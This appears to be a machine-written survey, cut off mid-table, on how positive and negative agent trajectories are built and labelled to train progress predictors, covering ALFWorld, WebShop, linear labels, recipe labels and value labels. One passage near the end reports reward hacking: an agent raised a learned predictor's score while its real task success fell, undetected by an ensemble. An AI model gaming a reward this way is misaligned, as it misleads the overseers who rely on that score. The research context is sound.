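# Learning to Predict Task Progress from Agent Trajectories: How Positive and Negative Examples Are Built and Labelled

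## What a progress predictor is and what it learns from

A progress predictor is a model that takes a goal and the record of what an agent has done so far, and returns a number for how close the agent is to that goal. The agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that works over many steps. It might move through a simulated house, click through a web shop or drive a robot arm. Most environments where agents work indicate success only at the end, if at all. A predictor gives an estimate at every step, and it learns from recorded attempts, some presented as good examples and some as bad. What it learns depends heavily on who chose those attempts and what numbers they assigned to them.

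### One household task, step by step

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan et al., 2020) introduced a simulator in which an agent does household chores by typing commands. One goal, generated from a template, is "put a hot potato in diningtable". The simulated house is the environment. It tracks where the potato is and whether it has been heated, changes when the agent acts, and returns a line of text after each command. The agent sees only that text, so it cannot see what is in a closed drawer until it opens the drawer. If a command fails, the environment returns "Nothing happens".

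A trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's observations and actions in one attempt, along with any rewards. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes one for the potato task. The last column below shows the native reward, which is the number the environment itself returns at each step.

| Step | Action | Reply, shortened | Native reward |
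|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | go to countertop 3 | You see a bread and a potato | 0 |
| 1 | take potato 1 | You pick up the potato | 0 |
| 2 | go to microwave 1 | The microwave is closed | 0 |
| 3 | heat potato 1 | You heat the potato | 0 |
| 4 | go to diningtable 1 | You see a bowl | 0 |
| 5 | move potato 1 | You move the potato to the table | 1 |

The native reward is one form of environment feedback, which is any signal of success or failure that the environment returns. ALFWorld's native reward is binary. If the task is to put a hot potato on the table, the reward is 0 until a hot potato is on the table and 1 once it is.

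For the same goal Shen and colleagues also print a trajectory by a program that picks its actions at random. It walks to a stove burner, opens an empty drawer, opens an empty cabinet and finishes at the toaster, with 0 at every step. Anyone who reads the two records side by side can tell by step 1 which attempt is getting somewhere, yet the native rewards are identical until step 5. A progress predictor has to make the distinction early, from the goal $g$, the observations $o$ and the actions $a$ up to the current step $t$:

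$$f(g,\; o_0 \dots o_t,\; a_0 \dots a_t) \rightarrow \hat{r}_t$$

### Completion, progress and the chance of success

At step 4 of the successful attempt, the agent is standing at the dining table with the hot potato in its hand. It has clearly not completed the task yet.

The agent's progress depends on the unit used to measure it. *ProgRM* (2025), a paper on agents that operate phone apps, defines progress as the percentage of the task that the agent has completed. Shen and colleagues define it as 1 minus the distance between the current state and the goal state. Both definitions leave open what to count, and more than one choice is defensible. At step 4, the agent has completed five of the six actions, which gives 0.83. Shridhar and colleagues count goal-conditions instead, and split a nearly identical potato task into three: heat some object, put a potato in the right place, and put a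 heated potato in the right place. By that count, the agent has met one of the three conditions, which gives 0.33.

The chance that the attempt will succeed from here is another separate quantity, because it depends on who acts next. A competent agent at step 4 will almost certainly finish, while a program that acts at random probably will not, even though its potato is just as hot and just as close to the table. The competent agent also had a high chance of success before it had done anything. An irreversible mistake can leave an agent with no chance of success after it has done most of the work, as when it sorts nine tenths of a folder and then deletes the one file it had to keep.

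The literature mixes these quantities freely. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the robotics literature and found models whose single output number stands variously for progress, likelihood of success, value (roughly, the reward still to be expected) or resemblance to the goal. They also stress that progress depends on history, so one observation may not be enough to judge it. In the potato task, for example, the reply at step 4 mentions a bowl on the table and would read exactly the same if the agent had never gone near the microwave.

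### What predictors are for

One use of a progress predictor is to choose between actions before the agent takes one. Shen and colleagues had a language model propose three candidate actions per step in ALFWorld (five in a larger environment), estimated the state each would lead to, and scored each candidate by its gain in predicted progress, minus a penalty for repetition. The agent chose an action after seeing the scores, and its success rate in ALFWorld rose from 34% to 56%. The predictor was StateFactory, the paper's own method, which is not trained on trajectories. It uses a language model to list objects and their attributes, then measures how well the list matches the goal. For this use, a predictor only has to rank the candidates correctly, so their absolute scores don't matter.

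Reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, asks for more. A reward that comes only at the end treats every step of a failed attempt as equally bad, including the good ones. *ProgRM* instead rewards each step by the change in predicted progress:

$$r_t = \mathrm{Prog}(s_t; g) - \mathrm{Prog}(s_{t-k}; g)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $k$ is the number of steps to look back, which was 1 in the main experiments. There is limited evidence that a progress predictor helps. On 150 test tasks in the WikiHow phone app, an agent trained with a model that judged only final outcomes completed 88 (58.67%). An agent trained with a progress predictor completed 93 (62.00%) when the predictor's training labels came from milestone rewards supplied by the environment, and 89 (59.33%) when an algorithm derived the labels from the trajectories. Most of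 the gain disappeared with the derived labels, though differences of a few tasks in 150 could easily be noise.

Other designs combine progress with other signals. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) adds progress rewards to the environment's sparse reward, along with a bonus when the agent's own progress estimate starts at 0 and, in successful attempts, ends at 1. The phone agents in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) learn from a score that gives equal weight to progress and efficiency. A language model acting as judge decides how many sub-goals the task needs. Progress is the share of those sub-goals that the agent reached, and efficiency is the number of sub-goals needed divided by the number of steps taken. An agent that reaches three of four sub-goals in eight steps gets 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, so the score is not the fraction of the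 task completed. Because one score per attempt cannot show which step went wrong, the judge also rates every action +1, 0 or −1.

The remaining use is to evaluate attempts, either while they run or afterwards. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives step scores by comparing an agent trained with reinforcement learning against its reference model, then uses them to pick the best of several attempts and to find the step at which a group of agents went wrong. Zhang and colleagues add monitoring, filtering training data and recovering from failure. A monitor that raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold needs scores that mean the same thing across tasks, and even a predictor that ranks actions perfectly may not produce such scores.

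### Two ways to train a predictor

Progress predictors are closely related to process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a reasoning chain or an agent's run. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the two standard objectives for training process reward models, and both apply directly to progress predictors.

The more obvious one is regression to a label. Somebody attaches a progress label $y_t$ between 0 and 1 to each step, and training pushes the prediction $r_t$ towards it. The usual penalties are the squared error and the cross-entropy:

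$$L = (r_t - y_t)^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad L = -y_t \log r_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)$$

If the label after heating the potato is 0.67 and the model predicts 0.50, the squared error is about 0.029. *ProgRM* instead uses cross-entropy, which is also lowest when the prediction equals the label. With either loss, the model learns to match the numeric labels, including any errors in them.

The alternative is a pairwise ranking loss. The model reads two trajectories, or two partial ones, gives each a score, and pays a penalty that depends on how far the preferred one comes out ahead:

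$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the model's probability that the preferred trajectory really is the better one. Suppose the preferred trajectory is the potato attempt up to the microwave, with a score of 1.2, and the rejected one is the random walk past the stove burner, with a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Other differences give other losses:

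| Preferred minus rejected | Model's probability for the right order | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.37, so a predictor trained this way has no fixed score for zero progress or for "finished". (Shen and colleagues, who train with this loss, also mention a centring term, which is usually added to stop the scores drifting as a group.) The advantage is that whoever makes the labels only has to get the order right.

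When the model separates a pair by a wide margin, as in the bottom row of the table, the loss is close to zero and the pair barely changes the model in training. A predictor that can already tell a cook from a random walk therefore learns almost nothing from more random walks as negative examples.

### The RewardPrediction benchmark

Shen and colleagues built a benchmark called RewardPrediction to test how well predictors estimate progress at every step. It covers five text-based environments. For each task, it pairs a positive example, a trajectory that completes the task, with a negative example, a trajectory produced by a random policy, which picks each action at random from those allowed.

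| Environment | What the agent does | Pairs | Native reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 336 | Binary |
| WebShop | Finds and buys a product that fits a description | 300 | Graded |
| BlocksWorld | Restacks blocks into a given arrangement | 250 | Binary |
| ScienceWorld | Elementary science experiments | 191 | Graded, 0 to 100 |
| TextWorld | Text adventures with keys, safes and chests | 150 | Binary |

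That makes 1,227 pairs, or 2,454 trajectories, which are used for testing. For training, Shen and colleagues generated a separate set of 35,000 pairs per environment, 175,000 in all. They used the pairwise loss to train six predictors, one for each environment and one on all five combined. Each predictor is a small language model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Its input is one text containing the goal, actions and observations in order.

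The benchmark's own table lists the WebShop reward as "dense", alongside ScienceWorld's. This is misleading if "dense" suggests frequent. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, define a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the purchase fits the request:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

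The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score for a product of the wrong kind. A request for waterproof sneakers with soft soles, in black and blue, under 90 dollars specifies two attributes, one option and a price limit. An agent that buys sneakers that meet every requirement except the soft soles scores 3/4. The agent receives this score when it clicks "Buy" and, as in ALFWorld, gets no reward before then.

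ScienceWorld is the only one of the five whose score can change during an attempt, and it accounts for 191 of the 1,227 pairs. In the other 84%, the native reward stays at zero until the end, so it is useless as a training signal for progress. For example, the native reward is 0 at both step 0 and step 4 of the potato attempt, so pairing those steps gives the ranking loss no preferred member.

The native reward would also be a poor standard for testing predictors. The benchmark measures error by EPIC distance, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 and here depends only on the correlation between predicted and true rewards along a trajectory. A predictor whose output rose in even steps from the countertop to the dining table would seem to behave sensibly, but it would correlate at 0.65 with the native rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and get an EPIC distance of 0.42. Counting the goal-conditions of Shridhar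 and colleagues would help only a little, because the count stays at zero while the agent finds the potato, picks it up and carries it to the microwave.

Somebody therefore has to make the labels. People can write them by hand, but this is expensive. A program can instead restart the attempt from each step many times and count how often it succeeds. This Monte Carlo method is common in mathematical reasoning, but it measures the chance of success rather than progress, and it needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* points out that agents take actions that may be impossible to undo, such as sending emails and deleting files. *ProgRM* notes that phone and desktop simulators are slow and often cannot restore an earlier state. Shen and colleagues made most of their labels by rule, using numbers that rise evenly over the steps of an expert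 demonstration and zeros for every step of a random policy.

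## Expert demonstrations as positive examples

Most of the positive examples in RewardPrediction come from solvers, programs that work out a sequence of actions leading to the goal. Text environments often include a solver, and Shen and colleagues recorded what these solvers did. The exception is WebShop, where they used recordings of people shopping because they wanted the positive examples to show how real users browse.

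| Environment | Who acts | Which runs |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Solver | 336 tasks, 56 from each of six types |
| ScienceWorld | Solver | 191 runs, without tasks the solver could not reliably finish |
| WebShop | People | 300 drawn from 711 successful runs |
| BlocksWorld | Solver | 250 of the 500 official problems |
| TextWorld | Solver | 150 newly generated games |

The demonstrations were selected for success before any were labelled. All 711 shoppers had succeeded, and Shen and colleagues call the 300 they kept "high-quality" without giving a further criterion. In ScienceWorld, their validity filter dropped tasks such as growing a plant or fruit because the solver could not reliably bring them to full progress.

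Without the filter, a run in which the solver stalls at 70% would still have its last step labelled 1, and a predictor would learn that an unfinished task is finished. But the filter also removes some slow tasks, such as growing fruit, which requires an agent to raise several plants and get them cross-pollinated. The benchmark therefore cannot be used to test how well predictors handle these tasks, where a running estimate of progress would be especially useful.

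### Random padding

Because the labels on an expert's steps rise evenly, a predictor could do well on expert runs by counting steps and ignoring what happens in them. To make this harder, Shen and colleagues pad each expert run with random actions:

1. They take the expert run, such as the six actions that put a hot potato on the table.
2. They add between zero and three random actions, which chance distributes over the start and the end.
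3. They spread the rising labels over the expert's steps only.
4. They give each random step the native reward that the environment returned for it.

A padded step before the expert begins normally gets a label of 0. In one positive example from TextWorld, the agent first inspects an irrelevant box, which is labelled 0, and the five useful actions that follow get labels from 0.20 to 1.00. A padded step after success can get a label of 1. In the potato run, the agent puts the potato on the table and then goes to the toaster, and the label stays at 1.00 because the potato is still where it should be.

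Padding at the start breaks the link between length and progress, at least in part. Three random steps have a label of 0, while a single expert step towards the potato has a label of 0.17, so the shorter record is the better one. The effect is modest, though. Take a predictor that outputs the step number and nothing else, and score it on the six-step potato run with the benchmark's own measure:

| Padding | Correlation with the labels | EPIC distance |
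|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| One step after success | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Three steps before the start | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Three steps after success | 0.94 | 0.17 |

Counting steps predicts the label well on positive examples, even with the most padding the method allows, but it fails on negative examples, where the label stays at or near zero however long the run is. Matching the lengths of the runs also helps. In eight of the nine pairs that Shen and colleagues print, the random run has exactly as many steps as the expert run, so total length can't be used to tell them apart.

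### When a padded step undoes the goal

Shen and colleagues pad the end of expert demonstrations with random actions, intending to teach a predictor that a task can remain complete despite some aimless activity. Walking to the toaster serves that purpose, but some random actions undo what the expert has just achieved.

In one BlocksWorld task, the goal is to stack the red block on the blue one and the blue block on the orange one. The expert does this in eight actions. After the seventh, the blue block is on the orange one, the hand is holding the red block, and the label is 0.88. The eighth action completes the tower, and the label becomes 1.00.

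If one random step is now added, the only legal move is to lift the red block off again, because all three blocks are in a single tower and the hand is empty. This recreates the exact state after the seventh action, which was labelled 0.88. The padded step, though, has to keep its binary native reward, which is 0 if the environment checks the blocks again and 1 if it records success once and never updates it. A predictor that judges the state correctly will therefore be marked wrong at one of the two steps.

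The risk that a padded step undoes the goal depends on the environment. Neither of the BlocksWorld positives in the paper has a padded ending. WebShop attempts stop at the purchase and TextWorld attempts stop at "The End", so no step can follow. In ALFWorld, a random action could take the potato back off the table, but it would be one choice among many harmless ones. Dataset builders can avoid the problem by testing the goal after each padded step and discarding any padding that breaks it.

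### Does the expert succeed?

The assumption that expert runs succeed is easy to overlook when the expert is a solver, but it is often false when the expert is a language model. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) worked with 11,338 expert runs in WebShop, of which 4,106 (36%) succeeded. Treating every run as a positive example would mislabel nearly two thirds of them.

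The same check matters for methods that learn by comparing trajectories. *Trial and Error* (2024) collects an agent's failed attempts, pairs each with an expert trajectory for the same task, and trains the agent to prefer the expert's. If the expert also failed, training on the pair may not help the agent, or may reinforce the wrong behavior.

Success is easy to check when the environment reports it. But Lan and colleagues observe that the expert succeeds mainly on simpler tasks, so a dataset of only successes has too few difficult ones. The ScienceWorld filter has the same effect on a smaller scale.

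### Is every step of a success useful?

Rising labels credit each expert step with an equal share of the progress. This is tolerable for a solver that takes a direct route, but people are less direct. One WebShop shopper, asked for a gluten-free packaged meal, opens a pasta product, reads its description, goes back to the product page and buys it. The two middle steps leave the shop unchanged, yet the label doubles from 0.40 to 0.80 between the first and second views of the same page. Reading the description arguably counts as progress, since the shopper had to find out whether the pasta was gluten-free, but it is harder to justify counting the click back as a fifth of the task.

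Another shopper needs black ankle-strap sandals for under $80. The first page lists summer sandals from one brand at $14.71. The shopper clicks through to the fourth page and buys sandals of the same brand for a few dollars. If the first pair would have met the requirements, three of the seven steps in this positive example only saved money, which the task did not require.

Agents also make detours. Shen and colleagues trace one of their ALFWorld agents as it tries to examine a CD under a desk lamp. The agent sees the CD at step 1 but leaves it there, explores, switches on the lamp at step 7, and returns to the CD at step 8. It then spends three more steps on what the paper calls redundant exploration before picking up the CD at step 12 and succeeding at step 13. If a dataset labelled this run as an expert demonstration, the redundant steps would get as much credit as switching on the lamp.

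### Does the expert's route stand for all good routes?

This is the weakest of the assumptions. In the potato task, the expert walks straight to the one countertop with the potato before it has seen what is on any of them. In a second printed example, it goes straight to the dresser that holds the CD it needs. A solver can do this if it has access to the simulator's hidden state, but an ordinary agent has to look around, and even a good one may open several empty cabinets before it finds anything.

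A predictor trained on these data sees hardly any positive examples of searching but many negative ones, because in random runs the agent finds many drawers and cabinets empty, and those steps are all labelled 0. Padding adds a little wandering to the positive examples, but usually labels it 0 as well. The predictor is therefore likely to score a sensible search like a random walk, at least until the agent finds the object. The human runs in WebShop do include searching, since people there compare products and turn pages.

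The order of steps can vary too. The agent with the CD switched on the lamp before it fetched the disc, but the reverse order would have worked just as well. With one demonstration per task, the data contain only one of these orders. A predictor may still generalise to the other, but its training does not require it to.

### Useful actions in failed expert runs

Lan and colleagues start from an expert's failed runs, which a success filter discards. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the standard method, an agent first imitates the expert's successes, then attempts the tasks itself and trains on its own successes. Both stages favour easy tasks, so the hard ones stay unsolved, although the expert's failed attempts at them often contain a sound plan or a key action.

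To find those actions, Lan and colleagues run five simulations for each expert run, in which the agent continues from states the expert reached. Suppose an expert searches well, opens the right product and then buys it in the wrong size. If the agent fails from the search page but succeeds from the product page, the expert's steps in between were probably beneficial. If it fails from every state after the wrong choice, that choice probably caused the failure. The method adds the beneficial actions to the training data and excludes the potentially harmful ones. An agent can learn from this data, for example, how to navigate the site and recover from a mistake.

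In WebShop, the resulting agent had a win rate of 62%, compared with 53.6% for rejection sampling fine-tuning and 35.6% for GPT-4. It also solved some previously unsolved tasks, which suggests that the discarded runs contained information missing from the successful ones.

Lan and colleagues report results for agents and did not train a progress predictor, but their results have a fairly direct implication for training one. If a failed expert run is used as a negative example and every step is labelled zero, a good search and a correct product page get the same label as random clicking. Restarts offer a way to separate the good part of the run from the bad, but they have the same limits as Monte Carlo labels.

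### Positive examples without an expert

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ARMAP*, drop the expert altogether. They let an ordinary agent act first and write the task to fit what it did. The steps are these:

1. A language model reads an observation from the environment and proposes an instruction, such as finding jeans in size 40w x 34l for under 200 dollars.
2. An agent tries to carry it out. It may well buy something slightly different.
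3. The language model reads the finished run and rewrites the instruction to match. The jeans are now straight-leg, in a light sandblast colour, and under 170 dollars.
4. The model alters some of the actions to produce a similar run that breaks at least one requirement. In this case, the agent chooses size 40w x 32l.

The rewritten instruction and the original run form the positive example, and the altered run is the negative. These negatives are much closer to success than random walks are. In another pair, both runs buy a set of small speakers within budget, but the negative buys 20-watt speakers when the instruction asks for 6-watt ones, so a predictor can tell the runs apart only by checking details such as the wattage.

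Chen and colleagues made 2,436 pairs for WebShop and 4,064 for ScienceWorld, far fewer than the 35,000 per environment in RewardPrediction. They used the pairwise loss to train a small model that reads text and screenshots and scores whether a trajectory fulfils its instruction. The score measures completion, so it is coarser than a progress estimate. They used the scores to guide agents, either by picking the best of up to ten attempts or by searching a tree of possible actions. The table gives average scores out of 100 for a strong agent and a weak one. "Greedy" means that the agent takes its most likely action each time.

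| Agent | Environment | Greedy | Best of several | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | WebShop | 50.4 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Llama 70B | ScienceWorld | 57.2 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| Phi 3.8B | WebShop | 42.4 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Phi 3.8B | ScienceWorld | 9.5 | 20.0 | 28.3 |

In ALFWorld, with about 1,600 pairs, picking the best attempt raised success from 18% to 30% on one set of tasks and from 30% to 45% on another. The gains are large for weak agents and in WebShop, but close to zero for the strong agent in ScienceWorld.

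Part of the gain comes from the search itself. When Chen and colleagues replaced the trained predictor with a large language model prompted to score attempts, the weak agent reached 26.5 with tree search in ScienceWorld, compared with 28.3 using the trained predictor. The gap was wider when choosing the best of several attempts, with 16.0 for the prompted model and 20.0 for the trained one. The trained model is also about twenty times smaller.

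The better evidence that experts are unnecessary comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained predictors on examples made by four different language models and used each predictor to guide the same 8-billion-parameter agent in ScienceWorld. The agent scored 29.9 without a predictor, 35.7 with one trained on data from Llama 70B, and 34.7 with one trained on data from Phi 3.8B, even though Phi scores below 10 when it attempts the tasks alone. An agent that performs the tasks badly can evidently still produce useful positive examples if someone correctly describes what it did.

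The amount of data matters more than the paper suggests. With a fifth of the data, Llama 70B scored 52.1 in ScienceWorld, below the 57.2 it gets with no predictor. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance does not fall dramatically with a fifth or a twenty-fifth of the data.

Describing a demonstration correctly is also difficult. In one ScienceWorld example printed in the paper, the instruction is to focus on a jug in the greenhouse and then move it to a green box in the kitchen, but the positive example ends when the agent focuses on the jug, without moving it. The pairwise loss can tolerate this because the paired negative never focuses on the jug, so ranking the positive higher is still correct. A progress label of 1 on the positive example's last step would be false, because the task is unfinished.

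Rewriting instructions cannot produce positive examples of tasks that the exploring agent never completes. If the agent never grows fruit, a language model cannot accurately describe any of its runs as growing fruit. The tasks missing from the solver's demonstrations are therefore likely to be missing from the rewritten examples too.

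## Progress labels for single steps

The simplest way to label the steps of a demonstration is linear interpolation, which Shen and colleagues use for the expert runs in RewardPrediction. If the expert needs $T$ steps, step $t$ gets the label

$$y_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

The first action counts as step 1 here. The potato demonstration has six actions, so each one adds a sixth to the progress label. For comparison, the last column gives the share of ALFWorld's three goal-conditions that hold after each action.

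| Action | Linear label | Goal-conditions |
|---|---|---|
| go to countertop 3 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| take potato 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| go to microwave 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| heat potato 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| go to diningtable 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| move potato 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rule requires only the length of the run, so nobody has to annotate anything or restart the environment. This probably explains much of its popularity. Zhang and colleagues describe robot methods that do the same with video, treating later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to completion.

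Linear interpolation assumes that every step advances the task by the same amount, so walking to the microwave counts as much as heating the potato. This assumption is less accurate for runs that are less direct than the solver's.

### A search, a detour and a dropped cup

Suppose an agent looks in ten empty cabinets and then performs the same six actions, starting with countertop 3, for a total of 16 steps. The tenth empty cabinet gets a label of 0.63, and finding the potato adds only 0.06. When the agent picks up the potato, the label is 0.75, compared with 0.33 in the demonstration, although four actions remain in both cases.

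The labels also depend on luck. If the agent had looked in only one cabinet before the countertop, that cabinet's label would be 1/7, or 0.14. In the unlucky run, the same first cabinet's label is 1/16, or 0.06. The two runs look the same at that point, so a predictor can't match both labels, and it minimizes squared error by predicting their average. Searching does have some value, because each empty cabinet rules out a place, but linear interpolation bases that value on the length of the search, which can't be known until the search ends. It also teaches a predictor to count steps, and a baseline that only counts steps does poorly on the benchmark, with an average EPIC distance of 0.540.

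Linear interpolation handles necessary detours better than labels based on resemblance to the finished page. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that wants to post a comment but must first leave the page to log in. If the task takes five actions, opening the login page gets a label of 0.20, which seems fair, whereas a resemblance-based label would fall at this step. But an expert who opens the login page by mistake, while already logged in, gets the same credit.

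Linear interpolation fails most clearly when a robot makes an error and then recovers. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving a cup from a table to a shelf when the cup slips and falls back onto the table. The robot may pick it up again and succeed, but the label keeps rising throughout. If the run has 20 steps and the cup falls at step 10, the label rises from 0.45 to 0.50 at that step. A robot trained on changes in progress would therefore receive a reward of 0.05 for dropping the cup.

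How much this matters depends on who made the demonstration. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, released 3,156 robot runs in which the robot handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. Every run ends in success, but some contain mistakes along the way:

| Task | Who controls the robot | Runs | Runs with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
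| Parcels | Human | 1,953 | 18 (1%) |
| Bottles | Human | 959 | 66 (7%) |
| Bottles | Learned policy, with human corrections | 244 | 179 (73%) |

Linear interpolation is therefore a fair approximation for runs by skilled human operators but a bad one for runs by a policy acting on its own. In practice, a predictor will mostly be used on policy runs.

### Key steps shared by successful runs

*ProgRM* objects to linear interpolation because runs contain "hollow" steps that achieve nothing, and because failed runs can contain real progress. Its solution is to find the steps that successful runs have in common:

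1. Collect the successful runs for one task and group similar ones together, since a task may have several good routes.
2. In each group, find the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of actions that occurs in every run in the same order, with gaps allowed. This list is the group's recipe.
3. Compare a new run with each recipe and choose the one that the run completes to the greatest extent. The matching actions are the run's key steps.
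4. Give each key step its position in the recipe divided by the recipe's length. Every other step copies the label of the nearest earlier key step.

Suppose one agent completes the potato task in seven actions, with a needless visit to the sink. Another also takes seven, because it first looks in a drawer. Their longest common subsequence is the six actions of the demonstration. The similarity of two runs is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the shorter run, here 6/7 or 0.86. That is above the threshold of 0.6, so the runs belong to one group. The recipe can now label a third run, which fails:

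| Action | Position in recipe | Label |
|---|---|---|
| go to drawer 1 | – | 0.00 |
| go to countertop 3 | 1 | 0.17 |
| take potato 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| go to sinkbasin 1 | – | 0.33 |
| go to microwave 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| heat potato 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| go to toaster 1 | – | 0.67 |

No key step comes before the drawer step, so there is no earlier label to copy and 0 is the natural choice. The visits to the sink and the toaster add no progress, and the failed run's labels still include credit for the four things done correctly.

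Two phone agents rarely type exactly the same text, so *ProgRM* lets typed actions match partially, using a language model to measure how similar the texts are. It counts two "do nothing" actions as only 0.4 of a match, because waiting is occasionally necessary but usually pointless.

The method needs several successful runs. If there is only one, its recipe is the whole run and the labels are the same as those of linear interpolation, so the method would not help RewardPrediction, which has one demonstration per task. A common subsequence can also include actions that all the successful runs share but the task doesn't require. For example, if every successful agent scrolls down before searching, scrolling becomes a key step.

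Labels made this way never fall within a run, even if the agent undoes a key step. The trained predictor's estimate can still fall, however. In one run shown in the paper, it dips when the agent needlessly presses the back button, then recovers. The predictor's inputs are the action history and the latest screen, so the estimate may have dipped because that screen usually comes early in the task.

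To test the labels, *ProgRM* compares predictions at key steps in the WikiHow app with the environment's own milestones, which are spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The baseline is an outcome model, which learns to predict only whether a whole run succeeds.

| Predictor | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Trained on milestone labels | 0.036 |
| Trained on recipe labels | 0.126 |
| Outcome model | 0.171 |
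| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning first | 0.177 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering directly | 0.638 |

The recipe labels do modestly better than the outcome model. The very low error for milestone labels is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same rule produced both the training and test labels.

The difference is larger when the models judge whether a finished run has succeeded. The outcome model wrongly accepted 22% of all runs, compared with 7% for the model trained on recipe labels and 1% for the one trained on milestones. Each model seems to have judged the agent it had helped to train, so these percentages come from different sets of runs. In one typical failure, the agent gave an article a thumbs-down when the instruction asked for a thumbs-up, and the outcome and recipe models sometimes scored such runs highly. Recipe labels make this scoring mistake easy, because a run that misses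 only the last of six key steps is still labelled 0.83.

### The chance of finishing as a label

Another approach labels each step with the agent's chance of finishing the task from there. In reinforcement learning, this chance is the step's value if the only reward is 1 for success.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, estimates values by repetition. The method's name is AgentPRM, which it happens to share with the separate method of Xi and colleagues. An agent attempts each task many times. For every pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$, a dictionary stores the set $G(s,a)$ of attempts that passed through it. The label is the average reward that those attempts went on to collect:

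$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|} \sum_{i \in G(s,a)} \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r^{(i)}_k$$

Here $r^{(i)}_k$ is the reward of attempt $i$ at step $k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a lower value makes later rewards count for less. Suppose ten attempts begin by walking to countertop 3 and taking the potato, and seven of them succeed. With $\gamma = 1$, the label for taking the potato is 0.7. With a lower $\gamma$, a quick success raises the label more than a slow one, so the label also partly reflects the distance to success.

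The environment has to restart the same task many times, but it never has to resume from the middle of an attempt. Because the state includes everything that has happened so far, two attempts share a label at a step only if they have been identical up to that step. Late in a long run, a step may belong to a single attempt, so its label is that attempt's discounted final reward.

Choudhury trains a predictor on these labels, uses it to improve the agent, then repeats the process with new attempts. With 10,000 attempts per round, a 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate on unseen ALFWorld tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, and finally 88.1%. It reached 91.0% when the agent proposed 16 responses at each step and the predictor chose among them. A companion method, InversePRM, learns from demonstrations instead of these labels.

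The new attempts are necessary because values apply only to the agent that produced them. When Choudhury continued training an agent against one predictor, success eventually fell from 82% to 70% while the predicted reward kept rising. The agent was learning to raise the predicted reward rather than to finish the task. Choudhury tried to detect this by training several predictors on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together.

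Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, spend their attempts more selectively. They arrange them as a tree, with states as nodes and actions as branches, and repeat four operations:

1. Start at the root and keep moving to the child with the highest $V + c\sqrt{\log N_{\text{parent}} / (1+N)}$. Here $V$ is the child's estimated value, $N$ is how often the search has visited it, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches.
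2. At the end of the branch, sample several possible next actions and merge any duplicates.
3. Let the agent finish the task several times from each new state, and average the outcomes.
4. Use these averages to update every state on the way back to the root. If a state has a value of 0.5 after two visits and gains two successors worth 1 each, its new value is (0.5 × 2 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.75.

Labels for states with too few visits are unreliable, so Xia and colleagues drop those states and train a predictor on the rest. The method needs an environment that can resume from a chosen state, as many text environments can.

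They trained on WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, then tested on those and six other kinds of task. The agent made five attempts, and a predictor picked one. The table compares the chosen attempt with a single attempt in which the agent always took its most likely action. Scores are out of 100.

| Selection | Nine tasks, weighted average | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 52.7 | 48.5 |
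| Predictor trained on tree-search values | 61.5 | 50.1 |
| Predictor trained on outcomes, with derived step scores | 54.7 | 35.4 |
| Untrained 8-billion-parameter model as judge | 52.1 | 29.3 |

Value labels give the best overall result, and 4,000 labelled states were enough to reach 57.6. On a set of planning puzzles, however, the score fell from 37.7 to 33.3 with value labels.

### How distance and chance diverge

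A value label can differ greatly from the distance an agent has covered. Assume that an agent gets each remaining action of the potato task right with probability $q$, and that a single wrong action ends the attempt. After step $t$ its chance of finishing is $q^{6-t}$. The same trajectory then has these labels:

| Action | Distance covered | Chance, $q$ = 0.99 | Chance, $q$ = 0.9 | Chance, $q$ = 0.5 |
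|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to countertop 3 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
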